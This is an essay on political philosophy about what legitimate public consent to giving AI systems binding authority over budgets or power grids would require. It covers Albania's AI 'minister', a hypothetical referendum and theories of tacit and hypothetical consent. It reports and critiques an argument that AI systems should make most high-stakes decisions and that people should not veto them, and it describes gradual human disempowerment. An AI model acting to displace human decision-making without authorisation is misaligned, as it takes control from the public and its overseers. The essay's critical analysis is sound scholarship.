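# What Legitimate Public Consent to Handing Decisions to AI Would Require

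## What public consent means and what would be handed over

Consent is an act by which one person changes what another may do. A patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut into the patient's body. Someone who signs a power of attorney goes further and gives a lawyer the authority to sell their house. Without the agreement, the same incision or sale would wrong the patient or the owner. Public consent is the same kind of act by a political community. Through a vote, or something like one, its members give a government, a firm or an AI system the authority to make decisions that bind them all.

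Consent is valid when it actually changes what others may do, and most accounts of valid consent share a few conditions. The person must have a real choice, meaning they could reasonably say no. They must understand the proposal well enough to weigh it. They must be competent, which rules out small children and people under anaesthetic. Their consent covers only what they agreed to, so a surgeon with permission to take out an appendix may not also take out a kidney. If the consent gives someone continuing authority, the person must normally be able to withdraw it.

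A patient who refuses an operation does not have it, but a voter who opposes a new tax still has to pay it if enough others vote for it. Despite this difference, the conditions for consent also apply to voting, and an honest count does not show that voters had a real choice or knew what the proposal contained.

### Legitimacy and its lookalikes

Consent is worth seeking because it may supply legitimacy, the right to make decisions for others. Writing about AI often confuses legitimacy with other good qualities. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) try to distinguish them for automated decision systems, by which they mean any computer method that makes or helps make decisions about people, from university admissions to bail. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask three questions about any kind of power: who holds it, how they use it and what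 they use it for. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how power is used, while expertise concerns both how it is used and what it is used for. Legitimacy concerns who holds it, so fully meeting the other standards doesn't settle whether the holder has the right to decide.

The main example is a friend who is hopeless with money. A skilled and caring investor would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but has no right to do so. Conversely, the apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, yet there was good reason to let it enforce the law against murder.

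Acceptance can also be mistaken for consent. People accept an arrangement when they put up with it, whatever their reasons, and pollsters can measure this. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, define legitimacy itself as a belief among the governed that power is rightful. Stone and Mittelstadt object that the governed can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Automated systems make such mistakes more likely because they look objective, their owners often keep the workings secret, and people stop questioning what they use every day.

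*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the other definition, in which "legitimacy" means public recognition. Abiri warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis if people did not regard its rule as rightful. Abiri agrees with Stone and Mittelstadt on the main point, that performing well is not the same as being authorised. They disagree about a contented public that has been deceived. On Abiri's definition, power over such a public is legitimate for as long as the belief lasts. That can't be enough for consent, since a person who agrees because of a lie has not given the liar any rights.

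Stone and Mittelstadt go through three theories that philosophers developed to explain when a state's power is legitimate, and find that none transfers easily to the power of automated systems.

Stone and Mittelstadt start with consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is judging them, so they cannot consent to it. Even with full disclosure, much of the public could not follow how a model with millions of interacting features reaches its result. The more serious problem is that people may be unable to refuse. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a family may find that every school within reach sorts its applicants by algorithm. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so they are the most likely to end up under systems they never agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes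 systems.

John Rawls's theory of public reason fails for a different reason. It holds that power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for basics such as equal political rights, where people who disagree about religion or morals may still share enough reasons to reach an answer. Building a bail tool raises narrower questions. Someone has to decide how many people who would never reoffend can be kept in jail to catch one more who would, and reasonable people disagree about the number.

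Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously more hopeful about democratic authorisation, where power is legitimate because everyone has equal influence over who gets it and on what terms. They argue that ordinary people don't have to settle technical questions, which critics say they cannot do. For example, a legislature licenses insurance companies, sets their capital requirements and forbids discrimination without fixing anyone's premium. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree because, as critics rightly point out, no real democracy gives its citizens equal influence. They still hold that some procedures fall so far short that they confer no legitimacy.

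These doubts concern individuals who each deal with a system on their own. A referendum would remove some of them, because voters would at least know that the system exists and nobody would need to find a rival provider. The problem of understanding would remain, and so would the problem of refusal unless voters could reasonably vote no. In the insurance example, authorisation works because the law sets limits on the insurer. This suggests that a referendum must specify the limits of the power it grants as well as who will hold it.

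### From advice to binding authority

Handover means giving an AI system authority to decide rather than only advise, and it comes in degrees. Suppose an electricity shortage forces a grid control room to cut power to some districts. In the mildest arrangement, an AI system recommends which ones and an engineer chooses. In the next, the engineer still approves every order but has ten seconds to do it, and has not refused one in a year. Formally, no authority has been handed over. In a third, the system cuts the power itself and the engineer can only halt it. In the most extreme, the law makes the system's orders binding, and an engineer who overrides one commits an offence.

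Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* divides this range into assistive systems, which support a person who still acts, and agentic systems, which act on the person's behalf. The distinction is useful, but even an assistive system can shift power. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a tool that produces risk scores for US defendants awaiting trial. The judge still decides, but Northpointe, the company behind the tool, gained influence over who stays in jail. That influence had belonged to the state, and no process had entitled the company to it.

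Letting an AI system decide is also different from trusting it. Here, people trust a system when it could do them serious harm and they rely on it not to. If an AI system writes a power grid's control software and the engineers cannot check all of it, they are trusting the system even if they make every decision about which districts lose power. A town that lets a system set its library's opening hours hands over a decision but places very little trust in the system, because badly chosen hours would do little harm and the council could change them back.

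Letting an AI make the decisions for a whole grid or a national budget usually also means trusting it with the power to do enormous damage, but the arguments for the two differ. Evidence that a system is honest and follows instructions is a reason to trust it with that power. It is not evidence that the system would weigh pensions against hospitals as the public would, just as a finance minister's honesty does not make the budget a good one. The public could sensibly agree to one and refuse the other, so consent to one should not count as consent to both.

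Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorisation that the user can revoke, clear bounds on what the system may do, oversight that the user can follow, a way to contest the results, and the preservation of people's practical ability to supervise and judge. The framework is for individual users of software, such as assistants that book restaurants in the background. Delegation by a whole country is very different, but most of the framework still applies. The usual lists of conditions for consent omit the last one, which may be the hardest to meet on a national scale. For example, the right to take back control of a power grid is of little use if nobody can still balance the grid by hand.

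### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has already announced something near the far end of this range. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar that had begun in January as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. According to The Journal's *Albania appoints 'corruption-free' AI-generated 'minister' to oversee public tenders*, Diella would take "all decisions on public tenders", the competitions through which the state awards contracts.

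The legal act behind it was much more limited. Albania's constitution allows only natural persons as ministers, and Diella was not on the cabinet list that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported. Instead, Article 2 of the decree approving the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. An Associated Press story in the Manila Bulletin (2025) places similar wording in the earlier decree that appointed Rama. On either account, it was the prime minister who gained authority. When journalists asked whether the appointment broke the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, according to Newsday (2025).

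When parliament met on 18 September, the government played a video in which the avatar told lawmakers, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function." This answers a question about entitlement with an appeal to performance, which is almost word for word the mistake Stone and Mittelstadt describe. The session broke up after 25 minutes of shouting. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, Fortune (2025) reported. Albanians had last voted in May, four months before Rama presented the minister, and they have had no vote on the handover since.

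A defender of Rama could say that elected majorities often create new offices without a referendum, and that this is the kind of democratic authorisation Stone and Mittelstadt favour. That seems right, but an authorisation covers only what its terms state, and the decree gave Rama a project to run but did not give an AI system the power to award contracts.

The affair also led to a dispute about personal consent. The avatar has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing for €1 million. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that her court filing describes a December 2024 contract letting the government use her likeness for the portal's chatbot for one year. Bisha says nobody told her about a minister. The government says her claim has no basis. If her account of the contract is accurate, the government exceeded the scope of her consent by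 treating her agreement to a chatbot as agreement to a minister.

Diella has not taken over the tenders. In February 2026 Shehu found that it was still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it decided anything. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella, whom they accuse of rigging tenders. No one had been indicted at that point, and the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development.

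On 17 November 2026 the government used the avatar to present a new model of centralised procurement (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). The Media and Information Agency's official account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that humans will still make the decisions. Rama said work on the new electronic system was only now ready to begin. In that system Diella would pull a company's paperwork from more than 40 public registers and supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids.

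Within fourteen months, the decisions to be handed over had gone from "all decisions" to none, at least officially. It is less clear what supervising an evaluation means. Like the engineer with ten seconds, officials who could overrule the system might never do so.

### The demand for a public yes, and an invented ballot

Rama did not say he needed a special mandate for Diella, but others now say that a public mandate is essential for the most powerful systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence, with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its first signatories. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outdo people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely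 and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The statement makes safety and public buy-in separate conditions, so even a proof of safety would not be enough to satisfy it. But "buy-in" could mean either valid consent or acceptance, which a poll might show and an advertising campaign might produce. The statement also concerns building such systems, and the public might agree to that without agreeing to be governed by them.

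The planning ballot is an invented case that makes the difference easier to see. A country holds a yes-or-no referendum on giving an AI system binding authority over its national budget and power grid, with no end date. The system's spending plans would take effect without a vote in parliament, and grid operators would have to carry out its orders. The government warns voters that a rival country has already given an AI system this authority. A no vote would keep the present planning system, which everyone can see is failing. The company that would supply the AI system pays for the yes campaign.

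Suppose every adult citizen may vote on the handover, nobody stuffs a ballot box, the count is accurate, and yes wins comfortably. The result would show that most of those who voted were willing, on the day, to go along with the handover, but not yet that the AI system, or the government and the company behind it, had gained any right to decide.

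## Whether good decisions could make consent unnecessary

A supporter of the planning ballot could reply that the vote was never very important. If the AI system would run the grid and spend public money better than parliament does, the country should use it, and asking the voters first only risks getting the wrong answer. To give this reply its best chance, suppose from here on that the system really would decide better. The full argument then has four premises:

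1. The AI system would make better decisions about the budget and the grid than people would.
2. Whoever makes better decisions for people has, for that reason, a right to make them.
3. Having a say matters only because it tends to produce good decisions.
4. If people do lose something else by having no say, the better decisions are worth more than what they lose.

### Authority as a service

The best-known defence of something like the second premise comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was not writing about AI. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has a right to give orders when following them helps people do what they already had reason to do.

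*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. People must act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. Getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. And the authority must base its orders on the reasons that apply to the people it commands, not on its own aims.

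Suppose an engineer in the grid control room has reason to keep the hospitals supplied during a shortage and to prevent a wider collapse, and she manages this more often by following the system's orders than by acting on her own calculations. On Raz's view, she should then treat an order to cut off a district as settling the matter. If she weighed each order against her own opinion, she would bring back the mistakes that the system avoids.

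Consent matters very little here. Kirby reads Raz as saying that it can make the difference for a regime that falls just short of the conditions, but otherwise only expresses support. A yes in the planning ballot would therefore be almost unnecessary for a good system and could do almost nothing to legitimize a bad one.

Even so, Raz's conditions don't support everything on the ballot. Handing over the grid meets them fairly easily, because hardly anyone cares about personally deciding how to balance an electricity network. The budget is harder to justify because, as Kirby explains, the condition about deciding for oneself protects autonomy, people's ability to define what is valuable in their own lives. Raz has individuals in mind, but a country choosing between pensions and hospitals is doing something similar.

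Raz also wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable". People can't reliably benefit from an authority if they can't tell who has it. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise, so it is unclear whether the condition belongs to the theory. If it does, an excellent system has no authority if nobody can tell that it is excellent. Voters could learn from years of published blackout figures that the system runs a grid well, but no such figures exist for budgets, because people disagree about what counts as a good budget.

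*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* raises the more basic objection that the normal justification thesis does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. This seems right. A tax law that a parliament passes binds people in a way that an economist's draft does not, even if the draft is better.

### The 2026 case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes the much bolder argument that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should change their values in response to moral arguments. The research organisation Forethought published the piece in June 2026 as a personal guest post by a former visiting scholar, Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog.

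The case for the first premise rests on virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can design AI systems with moral aims, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. The systems could also become far more intelligent than humans and respond to events that move too fast for a cabinet to meet and decide. Human moral judgement has a bad record. Nearly every past society practised some cruelty that it thought normal, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. Bentham's Bulldog expects most future beings with feelings to be digital, and thinks humans left in charge may neglect them as they now neglect the suffering of wild animals.

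Bentham's Bulldog argues against the compromise of letting AI systems advise while people decide, on the grounds that people would ignore the advice where they most needed it, on moral questions where the right answer strikes them as bizarre. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

As preconditions, the essay requires strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems must also be good at philosophy, highly intelligent, stable in their preferences and open to changing their values for good reasons, and must have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company. The planning ballot requires none of this, so Bentham's Bulldog could vote no without contradicting the essay.

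On the loss of democratic control, Bentham's Bulldog argues that we already elect representatives instead of deciding everything ourselves, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks the public must approve which cancer treatments scientists develop. On this view, participation is at least plausibly valuable only for its results. Even if it also has value of its own, the argument goes, the stakes outweigh that value, because billions of digital beings might benefit for every human who lost a say.

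The argument depends mostly on that last step, which doesn't apply to the planning ballot because one country's grid and budget do not affect billions of beings per voter. Handing those decisions to AI would mean fewer blackouts and better-spent taxes, but the public would lose control over its own money. Someone could still think the trade worthwhile, but they would have to argue that those benefits justify that loss.

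Another problem is telling whether the systems are good at ethics, since they can't prove their skill by winning, as Carlsen does. In Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could even recognise an AI that was better than any human at philosophy, and Moorhouse doubted that having AI systems evaluate one another would work well enough. If Raz is right that authority must be knowable, this doubt alone could leave a morally brilliant system without authority over moral questions.

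The essay denies that a public refusal should be decisive, but it does not argue against asking people. Some of the routes it describes involve their agreement, and the podcast considers an elected "President Claude".

### Agreement that nobody gave

Some philosophers have tried to keep the link with consent without requiring people to actually agree. The older attempt is hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under stated conditions. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, describe it as a moral test of whether reasonable people, under impartial conditions, would agree to the rules that govern them. Rawls used a test of this kind, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. For the planning ballot, the argument would be that any sensible voter who knew how well the system performs would accept it,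 so the government may treat everyone as having accepted it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind of contract. If you would have sold me your bicycle for £200 yesterday had I asked, I still can't take it from your hallway today and leave £200 on the table, because you never agreed to sell it. Your willingness to sell yesterday may show that the price was fair, but it doesn't replace your agreement.

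Doctors rightly rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious, because they cannot ask the patient. They also try to work out what this particular person cares about. A pianist, for example, might prefer a riskier operation that spares her hands. In the planning ballot, the government can ask the voters. If they say no because they don't know how good the system is, the government has a reason to tell them and ask again. Better prediction would not remove the need for a vote, because even if a model could forecast every citizen's informed vote perfectly, no citizen would have voted.

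Hypothetical consent also fits badly with the case for handover. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to be most valuable where they do what people oppose. In those cases, consent cannot rest on what voters want now. It has to rest on what they would want after long reflection had changed their minds, which has little to do with the actual voters.

Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, proposes a different substitute, which he calls normative consent. He starts from the view that nobody has authority over people who have not consented to it, which he calls the "libertarian clause" of consent theory. Those who hold this view accept that consent can be void, for example when someone obtains it by threats, but they treat a refusal as effective however bad the reasons for it. Estlund asks why a refusal should never be void. If it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, perhaps the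 refusal has no effect, and the person comes under the authority just as if they had agreed.

The idea is most plausible in an emergency. Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, describes a group that faces a danger too big for any one person to handle. Someone takes charge and gives the right orders. If it would be wrong for the others to refuse, on Estlund's view she has authority over them whether or not they agree.

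Maring argues that accounts of this kind fail, using Occam's razor, the principle of not assuming more than an explanation needs. If a river is flooding the village, the neighbours already have a duty to carry sandbags. That duty explains why they should do what the woman giving orders tells them, so there is no need to assume that she also has a right to their obedience. If they only have a duty to save the village, they can ignore an order that doesn't help to save it, whereas if she had authority, they would normally have to follow some mistaken orders too.

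Estlund himself accepts that a wrongful refusal often still counts. His example is a neighbour who won't let you into their garden to fetch your dog, just to annoy you. The neighbour is behaving badly, but if the dog is in no danger, you may still have to stay out. He suggests that people may have a stronger interest in not being interfered with than in not having duties to obey, and admits that it is unclear where to draw the line between the two. The planning ballot would involve both, since households would have their electricity cut off and grid operators would have to obey orders.

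Voters plausibly have a duty not to leave the country with a failing grid, but they could fulfil it by hiring more engineers, using the system as an adviser, or giving it authority over the grid for one winter. Voting no would be wrong only if this package were the one decent option, and being better than the present system doesn't make it that. Normative consent has more force in a much narrower case. If the grid were hours from collapse and voters were asked to let the system order emergency power cuts until morning, someone who refused for no good reason might be in the wrong, but it wouldn't follow that the system may run the budget indefinitely.

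The theory also makes the referendum look odd, because if a no result would be void, the voters are under the system's authority whichever way they vote. Somebody would also have to judge that the refusal was wrongful, and a government that had just lost the vote would be a very poor judge of that.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Neither substitute makes the voters' consent unnecessary in the planning ballot. Estlund also rejects the remaining claim, that making better decisions gives someone the right to make them, by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

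He supports this with a religious example. Suppose one religion is true. Its followers then know better than anyone else how people should live, and if those who know best should rule, everybody else should obey them. Few people would accept being ruled this way by followers of a religion they don't share. Estlund concludes that a justification for political power has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones. He doesn't count unreasonable objections, such as those of someone who rejects equal rights because they think their own race should rule.

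This objection succeeds against the second premise. Reasonable people can doubt that an AI system can weigh pensions against hospitals well, and their doubts count even if it can. The objection is weaker against Raz, who already requires more than expertise, and weaker still if authority has to be knowable. It also doesn't prove that consent is necessary, and Estlund denies that it is. It shows that the system's supporters need a further justification that reasonable doubters could accept. A fair vote is an obvious candidate, though Estlund leaves room for others.

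Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, challenges the third premise, that having a say matters only for its results. He imagines an AI called Landru that designs legislation from data on the whole population's wishes. Its proposals are so good that politicians start to adopt them routinely. One day a politician departs from its advice, things go badly, and the public is furious. The country then votes in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically.

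Slater stipulates that Landru's laws are better than the politicians' laws and are what the public would choose if it were fully informed. He still thinks they lack what he calls authorisation. If an assistant orders new office furniture without being asked, the employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if they were going to ask for the same furniture next week. Similarly, Slater thinks a society is autonomous only if it makes the important decisions about its own life, rather than merely getting the decisions it would have made.

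Landru won a referendum, but Slater thinks autonomy requires more. In his view, it depends on how a person or a society lives over a long period, so the public needs a regular say. He raises the possibility of a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, but does not fix an exact interval. The public must also be able to learn why the system favours one policy over another, although it is enough if some people can follow the explanation and pass it on. The planning ballot, with one vote and no end date, would not give the public a regular say, and it includes no guarantee that they could learn the system's reasons.

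Bentham's Bulldog's comparison with representative government does not defeat this argument, because voters choose their representatives again every few years. A more serious problem is that Slater assumes that what makes a person autonomous also makes a nation autonomous. When 60 per cent of voters approve a policy, it's unclear in what sense the other 40 per cent are authors of their own lives.

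A second version of the assistant example also limits what the argument can prove. Here the employer has told the assistant to make a wide range of important decisions alone. Slater says the assistant does not wrong the employer, although the employer may still feel that something is missing. So general consent can give permission and still reduce the giver's autonomy. Slater gives a good reason to think that having a say has value beyond its results, and so to reject the third premise. He does not show that this value always outweighs better decisions, which the fourth premise denies.

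### Do people want a say for its own sake?

The third premise is also related to the empirical claim that people care about having a say only as a means to good results. Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation*, tested this claim in a laboratory at Trento University with 98 participants, nearly all students. Each participant could earn 100 units of experimental money, each worth about six euro cents, by moving sliders on a screen. Participants were supposed to pay a 30 per cent tax, but nobody checked and there was no penalty for not paying.

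The tax went to public bodies from a list of ten, which included the Red Cross, a local hospital, the army and the tax authority. Participants marked the ones they were happy to fund and guessed which three would be most popular. They then chose how much tax to pay under each of four arrangements:

| How the recipient was chosen | Average tax paid, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At random, with no say for participants | 4.3 |
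| The most popular body got everything | 8.2 |
| The top three got a half, a third and a sixth | 10.9 |
| Every body got a share in proportion to its support | 11.5 |

Participants would also pay to escape the random arrangement, between 4 and 5 units on average. The amount depended heavily on whether they expected to like the result. It rose by about 1.4 units for each of the three expected favourites they were happy to fund. For someone who liked none of the three, the estimate was 1.1 units, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

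Engel and colleagues concluded that people want a say mostly to get good results, but that having a say also has a small effect of its own. Engel (2026), in the Max Planck discussion paper *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment but mentions only the first part of that conclusion. Anyone who knew the experiment only from the 2026 paper would think it supported the third premise more clearly than it does.

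The evidence for the separate effect is weak, however. The main argument for it is that the gaps between the arrangements stayed exactly the same after the researchers adjusted for how many expected favourites each participant liked. But that adjustment could not have changed the gaps, because every participant chose a payment under all four arrangements and the number of favourites they liked was the same in each. The researchers also ran a more useful check, testing whether the importance of having a say depended on how many of the bodies people were happy to fund. They found no significant difference, but they had wanted 134 participants and got 98, so they could easily have missed one.

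Their pilot study suggests that results matter. When participants had no say, the money went to the Red Cross, which an earlier survey had found to be the most popular recipient. The researchers report that the charity's popularity masked the effects of having a say, and they used a randomly chosen recipient in the main experiment. The pilot resembles the planning ballot more closely than the main experiment does, because in the ballot the alternative to having a say is a system that decides well.

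Outside the laboratory, *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports that letting people take part in local budgeting durably raised their belief in the government's legitimacy but had no overall effect on whether they paid their taxes. Tax compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among everyone else.

Even if better studies showed that people care only about results, that would be evidence that they would accept a competent AI system, not that they had consented to one.

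Competence still matters a great deal. Estlund points out that if fairness were all we wanted from democracy, we could toss a coin instead of holding elections. A coin toss would give everyone equal influence, since nobody would have any, and it would cost much less. Almost nobody would accept it, because we also expect a procedure to make reasonably good decisions. If the planning system really would decide better, voters have a strong reason to vote yes, and a parliament that keeps its power should have to explain itself when it ignores the system's advice. But if voters say no, even if that is a mistake, the system gains no right to run the budget.

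## Whether silence or everyday use counts as consent

A government that feared losing the planning ballot might decide that it didn't have to hold it, on the grounds that the public has been consenting for years. It could point out that people already ask AI systems about their symptoms, use them to draft letters and follow their directions home. Most users have clicked "I agree" many times, and some have voted for parties that promise more AI.

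Anyone who treated silence or everyday use as consent to handing decisions to AI would be claiming tacit consent. People give tacit consent through conduct or silence where everyone understands those to express agreement. Unlike with hypothetical consent, people are supposed to have actually given it.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The classic version of this claim comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that only a person's own consent can make them subject to a government, but hardly anyone has ever expressly agreed to be governed. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether by owning land, lodging there for a week, "barely travelling freely on the highway" or simply being in the country. He reasoned that people who join a political community put their land under its jurisdiction along with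 themselves, so whoever uses the land afterwards takes it on the same condition.

Even Locke gives tacit consent limited force. It lasts only while a person enjoys land or other benefits under a government, so a landowner who sells up is free to leave and join another state, whereas someone who has consented expressly is normally a subject for life. Foreigners who spend their whole lives in a country must obey its laws, but they don't become members of it without an express promise. On this account, a driver on a motorway where an AI system sets the speed limits would have to obey them while on that road, but driving there would not help to authorise the system to run the national budget.

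In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argues that staying in a country can express consent only if people think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance because they were born there. Many of them also can't leave. A poor peasant or artisan knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume says that treating this person's staying as consent is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep freely accepts the captain's rule by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning.

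Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought it was very rare. He thought the nearest thing to real tacit consent was a foreigner settling in a country whose ruler and laws he already knew. Someone who read up on an AI system and then moved to a country it already governed might consent in this way. People who found the system governing the country they grew up in would be more like the man in Hume's example who is carried onto a ship asleep. His staying aboard doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority, because he would drown if he left.

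The ship comparison has a weakness, because having no good alternative doesn't always cancel an obligation. Class notes from Pomona College contrast the kidnapped sailor with an injured person who needs a doctor. The patient has hardly any choice and still has to pay. But the cases differ if the patient asked for treatment, because the sailor has said nothing and his staying on board shows only that he doesn't want to drown.

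### When silence means yes

Silence can still be genuine consent. *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (Simmons, 1979) gives the example of a company board. The chairman announces that the board will hold a compulsory meeting next Tuesday at eight instead of at the usual time on Thursday, and asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby consented as fully as if they had said "aye". The chairman now has a right to move the meeting, and the members have a duty to attend on Tuesday.

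Simmons sets five conditions for silence to count:

1. People know that someone is asking for their consent.
2. They have a definite period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not be extremely harmful to them.

Jones's board meets all five conditions. It would fail the fourth if its traditions required objectors to perform a perfect back handspring, and the fifth if Jones were also the local magistrate and had every objector sacked and jailed. Minor consequences don't invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet for fear of losing a lift to the station has still consented.

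Living in a country fails most of these conditions, because nobody asks residents for their consent. Simmons considers a state that does ask, by telling its citizens that they consent to its authority unless they emigrate. The state could even pay for the poor to move. But home, family and friends "cannot simply be packed on the boat", and for most people losing them would be at least a small disaster. Simmons doubts that staying would count as consent even under these terms.

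In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward thinks Simmons requires too much awareness for silence to count as consent. Suppose one board member is daydreaming when Jones makes the announcement. The member never meant to agree, but the others could reasonably say, "You didn't object, so you have to be there." Edward proposes that people need only be responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer meets this condition because they could have paid attention.

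Edward seems right about the daydreamer, which matters because few voters follow AI policy closely. If a government put a plain question to the public, publicised it and allowed plenty of time, people who ignored it would have a weak complaint. But in Edward's example Jones does ask. If Jones had never mentioned Tuesday, no one on the board, including the daydreamer, would have consented to it.

### Using, clicking and voting

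Simmons designed the conditions to test whether silence counts as consent, but they are also a good test of things people do for reasons other than giving consent. The table applies them to three kinds of conduct that a government might treat as consent to the handover in the planning ballot.

| Condition | Using AI products | Accepting terms of service | Voting for a party that favours AI |
|---|---|---|---|
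| People know someone is asking for consent | No | Yes to the company's terms, no to a handover | Only if the party campaigns on the handover |
| Definite period for objecting | No | Yes, before the click | Yes, up to the close of polls |
| Clear end to that period | No | Yes | Yes |
| Objecting is easy | No, since nobody records it | Yes, but only to all the terms at once | Yes, but only to the whole programme |
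| Objecting is not ruinous | Usually, but not for those whose job depends on AI | Depends on the service | Yes, in a free election |

Everyday use is the weakest evidence of consent. A nurse who checks a dosage with a chatbot thinks she is only checking a dosage. Nobody has told her that this counts as consent to putting an AI system in charge of the power grid. She has no deadline for stopping if she objects, and nobody would take her stopping as an objection. If the hospital requires the software, she could lose her job by stopping.

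To fix this, the government would have to announce that anyone who uses AI after 1 March agrees to the handover, unless they hand in an objection at a post office before then. Objectors would have to be allowed to keep using AI, or the nurse would still risk her job. But then using AI would no longer separate those who agree from those who don't, and only the objections would matter. This would amount to a referendum in which everyone who didn't vote was counted as a yes.

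Accepting terms of service looks more promising because clicking "I agree" is express consent to something. Edward points out that people who sign a contract without reading it can consent to what is in the small print. That is reasonable for a late fee, which anyone might expect to find there. But nobody expects a photo editor's terms to change how the country is governed, so users who miss such a clause haven't been careless.

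Asking users separately, in plain words, and letting them refuse without losing the service would solve that problem, but their agreement still wouldn't authorise the handover. A user may let an AI assistant run their own bank account, but the national budget doesn't belong to any one user, and a software company has no standing to collect the public's agreement to hand over control of it.

Of the three, voting is the most plausible form of consent. The philosopher John Plamenatz argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that the average voter does not intend to consent to anything. A vote usually expresses approval, which is an attitude and not an act of consent. Simmons also notes that Plamenatz elsewhere counted abstaining as a kind of consent. If so, people who vote for the pro-AI party, vote against it or stay at home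 have all consented, and it is hard to see how anyone could refuse.

Simmons's reply doesn't make elections meaningless. A party that wins after promising to license AI systems has a good claim to do so. But a voter who likes the party's pension policy and dislikes its AI policy can't vote for one and against the other. In the United States, it would be hard to interpret a vote as a judgment on AI at all. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which few people thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

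At a minimum, the party would have to publish the terms of the handover before the election, and voters would need a serious rival that opposed it. Even then, they couldn't vote on the handover alone, which the planning ballot does allow, whatever its other faults.

### A handover in small steps

A country could also hand over its budget and grid without anyone proposing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power. States and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, states and companies have less reason to keep people satisfied. Voting and consumer choice may also lose their force. Losing influence in one area speeds up its loss in another, for example when firms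 that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this loss of control could be effectively irreversible.

Suppose the planning ballot never takes place. The grid company buys an AI system to advise its control room. After a blackout that it blames on slow approvals, it gives engineers ten seconds to overrule the system. Several engineers retire and the company doesn't replace them. Meanwhile, the finance ministry starts using the system to draft the budget, and parliament gradually stops amending it because the changes keep turning out badly. Everyone involved was entitled to do what they did. By the end, the system decides almost everything, and nobody has asked the public.

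People can agree to each step without agreeing to where the steps lead. Letting a neighbour use your drive for a weekend, then your shed, then your spare room, does not mean you have agreed to give them your house.

Simmons's conditions help to explain why the public has no good time to object. In the first year, refusing is easy, but an objector seems to be making a fuss about an advisory tool. By the tenth, nobody is left who can run the grid by hand, so objecting has severe and possibly ruinous consequences, even though no one has threatened anybody.

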